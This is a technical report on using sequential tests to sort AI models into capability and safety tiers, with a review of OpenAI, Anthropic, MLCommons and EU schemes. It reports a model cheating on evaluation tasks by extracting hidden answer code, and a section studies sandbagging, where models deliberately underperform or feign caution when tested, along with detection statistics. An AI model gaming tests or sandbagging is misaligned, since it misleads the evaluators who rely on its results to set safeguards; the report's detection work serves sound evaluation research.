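The error limits of a sequential test hold only if the model's answers follow the formula used to score them, and language models depart from that formula in several ways. The evidence for this comes from benchmarks and evaluations that do not assign levels, so the effects on classification described below are calculated rather than measured.

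### One scale for all items

A series of cuts makes sense only if a single number, θ, puts the models in order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this for eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain the differences between models. For this part of the analysis, they used the 134 of their 192 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Two factors fit best by some of their criteria and three by others, but one factor fits poorly by all of them.

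Some of the benchmarks are even negatively correlated. Models that refuse more harmful requests on HarmBench tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful. When the researchers averaged these two with a third refusal benchmark, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the scale should measure before choosing items for it.

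Scores on capability benchmarks tend to correlate strongly, but a single scale can still misrepresent a model's ability on some tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, measures ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. A model with a ten-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on those tasks.

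If a test mixes such domains, the level can depend on which items the model happens to get. Suppose a model has an ability of 2.8 at finding faults in web applications and 1.0 at finding them in compiled programs. The upper cut is at θ = 2, with a zone from 1.5 to 2.5, and every item has $a=2$ and $b=2$. An SPRT that treats the items as one scale gives these results:

| Share of web items | Apparent ability | Chance of "above the cut" |
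|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.24 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.95 | 43% |
| 30% | 1.65 | 11% |

A longer test with a narrower zone would make each of the conflicting verdicts more certain without resolving the conflict. Adaptive selection can worsen the problem by drawing most items from the domain with the most informative ones. The simplest remedy is to fix each domain's share of items in advance, as large school testing programmes do for content areas.

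Another remedy for items that draw on several abilities at once is to classify models along a single line, called the reference composite. Each item has a vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ of discriminations, one per ability. The reference composite follows the direction that best summarises these vectors, which is the leading eigenvector of $\sum_i \mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}$. The evaluator places the cuts along this line, and the SPRT compares two points on it, one on each side of a cut.

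Suppose 70 items have a discrimination of 2 for web applications and 1 for compiled programs, and 30 items have the reverse. The composite weights the two abilities by 0.80 and 0.60. If the cut is at the point where both abilities equal 2, its composite value is 2.80, and the model in the example is just above it at 2.84. With 30 items of the first kind and 70 of the second, the model's value would be 2.47, well below the cut. The composite therefore gives the level a definite meaning, but the weights come from the make-up of the bank rather than from a judgement about risk. Different selections of items can also give different verdicts even on a model far from the cut, unless the evaluator estimates both abilities and converts them into a composite value.

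A safety evaluator may do better to classify the model separately in each domain and base the safeguards on the highest level. A weakness in one domain then can't offset a dangerous strength in another. This requires a test for each domain, and each test has its own chance of error.

### Item parameters estimated from few models

The SPRT treats difficulty and discrimination as known. Test developers often calibrate items for people on thousands of test takers, but there are far fewer language models. To measure how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly divided their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%.

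The loss is so large because when an item separates a small group of models perfectly by chance, the fit raises its estimated discrimination without limit. Regularization counteracts this by adding a prior distribution that makes extreme values less plausible. With regularization, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

Overestimated discrimination makes a test stop too soon. In the earlier example with $a=2$ and a zone of 0.5 on either side of the cut, a model at the edge of the zone had a 5% chance of the wrong verdict. If the items' true discrimination is only 28% of the assumed value, that chance rises to 30%. With regularization, true discrimination is 68% of the assumed value and the chance is 12%, so regularization removes most of the added error. Not every item's discrimination is overestimated as much as that of the top 25, but adaptive selection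 tends to choose those items. Suen found in a simulation that calibration errors did almost no harm, but the items were calibrated on 1,000 examinees.

Errors in the estimated difficulty of items move the cuts between levels. If the evaluator overestimates the difficulty of every item near a cut by 0.3, each success counts for too much, and the effective cut is 0.3 lower than intended. Independent errors partly cancel, so with 16 items and a typical error of 0.4, the cut moves by about 0.1. However, models near the cut mostly get the same items, so the cut moves in the same direction for all of them, and repeating the test does not reveal the error. Each cut has its own error, so the width of a level can also change. If the lower cut is 0.1 too high and the upper one 0.3 too low, a middle level that should be 2.0 units wide is only 1.6 wide.

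METR's time horizons show how large such errors can be. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, not by the answers of other models. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks whose length a researcher had only estimated, the factor was four. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, which makes strong models look better than they are. One correction reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the reduction is 30%, a cutoff labelled ten hours is really at seven, and the test wrongly places models with true horizons between seven and ten hours above the cutoff.

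An evaluator can limit these errors by calibrating on as many models as possible, regularizing the fit and widening each zone by the likely shift in its cut. Measuring the items nearest the cuts with extra care also helps, because these items affect the level most.

### Too few items at the highest cut

Hard items are scarce because they are expensive to write and check, and because models keep improving. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

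Suppose an evaluator wanted a cut at 16 hours, with an indifference zone from 8 to 32 hours. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that its chance of success falls from 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes to 50% on tasks of 12 hours. At this shallow slope, one answer on a 16-hour task moves the SPRT total by only 0.41, so a verdict requires eight more successes than failures, and five tasks can never be enough. A model at the edge of the zone would need about 36 tasks on average, which is more than there are tasks of eight hours or longer. If the zone ran from 4 to 64 hours, a lead of four would be enough, but the verdict would be weak evidence of which side of 16 hours the model is on.

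With so few hard items, changing a handful of them can change a model's level. When METR moved to the larger suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which would move the model above a cut at three hours. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. When METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven, which would move the model below a cut at eight hours. Most of the difference came from five research engineering tasks, on which the model's high scores seemed legitimate.

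Easy items can't make up for the shortage, because they add almost no information about a strong model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) points out that 82 of the tasks take a human less than four minutes and that Claude Opus 4.6 solves 98% of them.

Very easy tasks can even make the result less accurate, because language models occasionally fail tasks far below their level. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original failures had flattened the fitted curve and so extended it further into the range of long tasks. In an SPRT, such failures instead push the model toward a lower classification. With a zone from 1.5 to 2.5, failing an item with $a=2$ and $b=-3$ lowers the total by 2, two-thirds of the way to the boundary. One of the alternatives METR tried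 caps the chance of success at 99.5%, however easy the task. With that cap, the same failure lowers the total by only 0.02.

The lasting remedy is to write more hard items. When METR enlarged its suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Until the items exist, an evaluator can leave out the highest cut or report it as undetermined. METR similarly does not give precise estimates above 16 hours.

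### Scoring rules that move a model between levels

Even with enough items, a model's classification depends on what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The table shows METR's estimates under three scoring rules, with levels based on two invented cutoffs at 40 and 160 hours, roughly a working week and a working month.

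| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | low |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | middle |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | high |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not make the three estimates agree. Error rates of 5% limit only the mistakes that chance causes under one scoring rule, so they do not cover the disagreement between the estimates.

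None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success can overstate it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

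A short sequential test is especially sensitive to rescoring. Under the 2PL, changing one answer from wrong to right raises the total by $a$ times the width of the zone. In the example with $a=2$ and a zone one unit wide, each change adds 2.0, and the two boundaries are 5.9 apart. Rescoring three answers from wrong to right adds 6.0, which can turn a "below" into an "above".

The evaluator should therefore fix the scoring rule before the test and repair any task that a model has exploited. If the right rule is still in doubt, the evaluator can classify the model under each reasonable rule and report the range of levels. With the invented cuts, the range for GPT-5.6 Sol would cover all three levels, and reporting it would be more accurate than reporting any single level.

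Automated judges cause a milder version of the problem. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly collected and scored answers from the same models, the typical model's results differed between runs on 2.8% of items with one judge and 25% with another. The two judges scored different benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the questions. The 2PL accounts for random variation between runs only if the evaluator calibrates the items with the same judge that scores the test. The software that runs the model also affects the results. On the same tasks, METR's estimate for GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes with its old system and 6.0 minutes with its new one.

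### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A sequential test has no way to correct for this, so a capable model that fails its first items gets the verdict "below" within a few questions, with the same nominal error rate as a weak model. Sandbagging casts doubt only on low verdicts, since a model can't solve hard tasks by trying less.

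Person-fit statistics look for answers that do not suit the estimated ability, such as failures on easy items combined with successes on hard ones. A common version is

$$l_z=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-P_i)\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\left(\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}\right)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $P_i$ is the predicted chance of success at the model's estimated ability. Strongly negative values mean that the pattern is unlikely.

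Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this statistic on 196 items from HarmBench. They gave the model a hidden instruction saying that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the sandbagging models appeared safer than they were, not less capable. They set the alarm threshold so that 10% of 171 ordinary models would trigger it. When a model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared, the alarm detected 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the wording of the instruction. When the model was cautious throughout, the alarm detected only 35%, because the answers looked like those of a model that really was safer. Each rate is based on only about ten runs per wording.

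A second check compared the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all cases. But a developer classifying a new model has no earlier estimate. The developer could use a predecessor's ability instead, but if the new model is better and also holds back, the two effects may cancel. The experiment also did not include models trained to evade detection.

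Sequential tests also weaken the person-fit check. They use fewer items, and adaptive selection favours items with a predicted success rate near 50%. At 50% the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the answer contributes nothing to $l_z$, whereas failing an item with a predicted rate of 95% contributes −2.8 to the numerator. To detect sandbagging, an evaluator should add some items that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model and use them only for this check. The added items offset part of the adaptive test's reduction in length.

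### Answers that are not independent

The SPRT adds up evidence as if answers were independent of one another once ability is known. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems systematically violate this kind of assumption. A model's errors often depend on a question's wording, format or surrounding context, and most benchmarks have only one wording per question. If that wording causes an error, repeating the question verbatim will probably produce the same error. Giving each question in a fresh context keeps one answer from influencing the next, but it does not remove weaknesses that affect several items.

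METR runs each task six times, but the repeats can add little information. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks is about 50%, six runs of one task provide about as much information as 1.4 independent items.

An SPRT that counted all six runs as independent items would stop far too early, and its true error rate at the edge of a zone would be roughly 34% instead of 5%. Even mild dependence would raise the error rate. In one of its alternative models, METR assumed that success rates vary between tasks of equal length with a variance of $0.1\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average rate. Six runs would then be worth four independent items, and the error rate would be about 12%.

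Results on similar tasks, like results from repeated runs, are not independent. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, and a model that can solve one task in a family is more likely to solve the others. METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. It also calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole families, then tasks within them, then runs. The ordinary SPRT has no such correction, and dependence affects it most at a cut where all the items come from a few families.

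The safest remedy is to use one run of one task from each family, which has little downside if the bank has many families near every cut. Otherwise the evaluator can estimate how much the dependence inflates the variance of the total and move both boundaries outwards by the same factor. In the mild case above, that factor is 1.5, so the boundaries move from ±2.94 to about ±4.4. The error rate returns to roughly 5%, and the test takes about 50% more runs.

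## How developers and regulators assign tiers now

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each sort models into at least three levels. They run benchmarks and expert tests, then use judgement to assign a level. Their boundaries for cyberattacks and biological weapons describe what a model can do, without a numerical cutoff. The safety grades of MLCommons, an industry consortium, have numerical cutoffs, so they are easier to turn into a sequential test.

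### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because it did not use them in its work.

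In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

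OpenAI first runs a set of automated evaluations on every covered model. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts. These options resemble the three actions in Wald's test, but the committee has no set boundary for when to stop. It decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

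OpenAI wants evaluations with high precision and high recall, but it gives no figure for either in its rules for measuring capabilities. Recall is the share of models above a threshold that the evaluations detect, so it equals one minus the under-classification rate. Precision is the share of "above" verdicts that are correct, and it also depends on the share of models that are above the threshold. If 10% of models are above the threshold and both error rates are 5%, recall is 95% but precision is only 68%.

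Combining two stages also changes the error rates. Suppose the committee orders a deep dive only after a model crosses an indicative threshold, and calls the model "above" only if the deep dive agrees. If each stage independently misses 5% of the models that are really above, the combined under-classification rate is 9.75%. Over-classification becomes rare because it requires both stages to err. A developer that mainly fears missing a dangerous model should therefore set the indicative thresholds low. OpenAI's committee can also order a deep dive when a model is merely close to Critical, which reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model.

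### From High to Critical in seven months

According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking test, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution.

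Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities, which lie above the upper threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It reported this conclusion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. In a test with several cuts, the equivalent verdict would be a range from High to Critical.

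On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives four main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities.
- OpenAI worried that this benchmark was contaminated, so it built a second one from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.
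- In an expert-led test, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.
- In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The announcement gives no error rate and no score at which a model becomes Critical. OpenAI released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the classification.

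The benchmarks alone could hardly have settled the level. A perfect score does not show how far a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest items. Twenty items are also very few. The earlier test, with a cut at 80% and a zone from 75% to 85%, required 24 successes in a row for the verdict "above", so even a perfect score on the 20 recent vulnerabilities would have left that cut undecided.

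The expert tests match the definition of Critical more closely, but they also leave room for judgement. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the announcement describes two. Careful evaluators could disagree about whether two are enough, because that depends on how well the skill transfers to other systems.

The labels also do not show how strong the evidence was. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, but called Astra Critical only after direct demonstrations. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, it did not yet use the label. Similar uncertainty led to the higher level at the High threshold but to an in-between status at the Critical threshold.

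OpenAI was also revising the rules attached to these levels. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a new version was coming and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

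### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its wording for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It bases this on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, from which Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the evaluations. Opus 5.5 also still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Most of the case against Mythos 5.1 having reached CB-2 had come from human testers, who found that it fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

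Anthropic made its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In its summary for Opus 5.5, it explains the decision in words and gives no error rate.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, but any uncertainty about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Suppose the earlier model's estimate is 0.5 below the cut with a standard error of 0.3, which leaves about a 5% chance that the model is really above it. A second model appears to be 0.1 better, and the standard error of that difference is 0.2. The second model's estimate is then 0.4 below the cut with a standard error of 0.36, and the chance that it is really above the cut rises to about 13%. After several such comparisons, a model could cross the cut even though each measured improvement was small. Checking every new model for the same disqualifying weaknesses, as Anthropic did here, reduces this risk.

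Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning that a model about as capable as Mythos 5 should fall on the same side of each threshold, but he objects that the autonomy evaluations are saturated and that Anthropic relies on impressions instead.

The wording of CB-2 has changed as well. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but if the new wording demands more capability, it raises the threshold, and some models that would have met the old one do not meet the new one. If the threshold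 were a number, outsiders could see whether it had changed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, places less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Zones and tiers outside the two companies

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework with three zones. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an intolerable risk. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or release.

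Developers that sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI set their own tiers for systemic risks, defined in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Two developers can therefore follow the Code but set different boundaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses a holistic assessment to identify systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks.

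The EU AI Act sets one numerical cutoff, presuming systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Applying this cutoff requires no test items, but training compute becomes a weaker indicator of capability as training becomes more efficient.

### AILuminate grades as a sequential test

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives responses that violate a safety standard, so its scale is one of safety, not capability. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has an official set of 12,000 hidden prompts and five grades. Most of the cuts are multiples of the violation rate of a reference system:

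| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very good | less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference rate is 4%, the cuts are at 0.1%, 2%, 6% and 12%. In this example, each zone runs from the cut divided by 1.25 to the cut multiplied by 1.25, so the zone around the second cut is 1.6% to 2.5%. All error rates are 5%. The evaluator runs one SPRT per cut, with boundaries at ±2.94, and "above" now means a worse grade.

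At every cut, a violating response adds ln(1.25²) = 0.446 to the total. A safe response subtracts 0.0092 at the 2% cut but only 0.00045 at the 0.1% cut. Dividing 2.94 by the average change per prompt gives the approximate length of the tests on either side of a model's grade:

| True violation rate | Grade | Test at the cut below | Test at the cut above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Poor | 74 prompts | – |
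| 8% | Fair | 319 prompts | 140 prompts |
| 4% | Good | 326 prompts | 301 prompts |
| 1% | Very good | 733 prompts | 635 prompts |
| 0.05% | Excellent | – | 13,000 prompts |

Both neighbouring tests must finish before the chatbot at 4% can be classified, which takes about 450 prompts on average, less than 4% of the official set. A chatbot exactly at the 2% cutoff needs about 2,100 prompts.

The top grade takes far more prompts. A chatbot with no violations needs about 6,500 to earn it, and each violation adds about 990. At a true violation rate of 0.05%, the test uses more prompts on average than the official set contains. Widening the zone to run from 0.05% to 0.2% cuts the minimum to about 2,000 prompts, but a chatbot at 0.2%, twice the permitted rate, could then receive the top grade up to about 5% of the time.

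Scoring errors also matter most at this cut. If an automated judge wrongly flags 0.2% of safe responses, a chatbot that never violates the standard will appear to do so at twice the permitted rate. The other cuts depend on the reference rate, which is an estimate. If 12,000 prompts give a reference rate of 4%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points, so the cut at three times the reference rate is uncertain by about one percentage point.

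### How the schemes compare

The AILuminate grades divide a single scale. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels come fairly close to doing the same, since Critical involves harder targets and more independence than High. Its biological levels differ more in kind, because High concerns help for novices with known threats, while Critical concerns help for experts with novel threats, or automation of the whole process. A specialised biological design model might help experts but not novices, and so meet the Critical threshold without meeting the High one, which is impossible on a single scale. CB-1 and CB-2 have the same problem.

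As with separate domains, the evaluator can apply the highest level reached. Toh and Jain propose a similar rule for deciding who may use a model. They rate the model on four criteria (capability, autonomy, domain of use, and purpose and safety record) and assign it the highest of three tiers that any rating indicates. Taking the highest tier protects against under-classification but makes over-classification more likely. If a model belongs in a lower tier on all four criteria and each rating has an independent 5% chance of being too high, the model is placed too high 18.5% of the time.

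Developers use numerical cutoffs mainly when they measure AI research. One of OpenAI's indicators of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic checks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Both numbers describe a company's progress, so neither can be used directly as a cut score for test items.

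| Scheme | One scale? | Numerical cut? | Extra caution about under-classification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | Roughly in cybersecurity, less so in biology | For self-improvement, in part | Yes, precautionary classification |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | No, different kinds of help | No | Yes, extra safeguards below CB-2 |
| Shanghai and Concordia zones | Ordered levels of risk | Not in the general definitions of the zones | Yes, an early-warning line |
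| EU Code of Practice | The developer decides | The developer decides | Yes, a required safety margin |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do. If a model might be sandbagging, the framework allows a conservative upper estimate. Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In an SPRT, this kind of caution would mean setting β smaller than α. Over-classification has drawbacks too, since OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including cyberdefence.

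### Formal rules and expert judgement

The argument for formal stopping rules is that they would let outsiders check a tier decision. If a developer fixed the items, scoring, cut and error rates beforehand, anyone with the recorded answers could recompute the level. Outsiders would notice if the developer kept testing until it got a convenient result, or moved the cut. Readers would also know from a stated β whether "not CB-2" allows for a 1% or a 20% chance of missing a model above the threshold.

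OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared capability thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, recommends basing these thresholds partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

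A sequential test would add little on this scale because text is plentiful. If the loss had a standard deviation of 2 per token and tokens were independent, a million tokens would fix the average to within 0.004. But perplexity may not track danger. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity, so a model could become dangerous without crossing the cut. He also notes that developers use different datasets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one tracking measure, and OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations.

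Defenders of expert judgement can cite Astra. No answer key could have included the two unknown flaws it found, and one complete attack on a hardened browser may reveal more than hundreds of easier items. A rule fixed in advance might not account for such a finding. A stated error rate would also be hard to verify, because it describes how often a procedure fails over many models near the cutoff, and OpenAI has so far named only one Critical model. OpenAI concedes that interpreting shared standards will always need "some degree of judgment".

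Wald's total can include expert findings if someone states how probable each finding is under both hypotheses. Suppose experts agree before the test that a model just above the Critical threshold has a 60% chance of breaking a hardened browser, and a model just below it has a 5% chance. Success then adds ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 to the total, which is not quite enough to decide at 5% error rates. A second success with the same probabilities, say against an operating system, brings the total to 4.97, which is enough to classify the model as Critical.

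The result depends heavily on those guesses. If the experts had given the weaker model a 20% chance each time, the two successes would add up to only 2.20 and leave the level undecided. The two attacks also draw on related skills, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. Writing the probabilities down would show where the experts disagree, though it would not make the probabilities accurate.

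Formal rules can also leave close cases open. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using the average harm on each model's worst 5% of prompts. It separated models into risk tiers only where their confidence intervals did not overlap and left the rest unresolved. Each average covers only about 45 prompts. The tiers also depend on which models are compared, so a developer would still need to set a fixed cutoff for triggering safeguards.

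A developer could combine the two approaches by letting experts raise the level that a formal test gives but never lower it. The final level could then be too low only if the test's level was too low, so the test's limit on under-classification would still hold. OpenAI's framework does not restrict its committee in this way. Restricting the experts would lead to more over-classification. If an automated test wrongly placed a model above a threshold, the developer would have to fix the test and run it again, because the experts could not overrule it.
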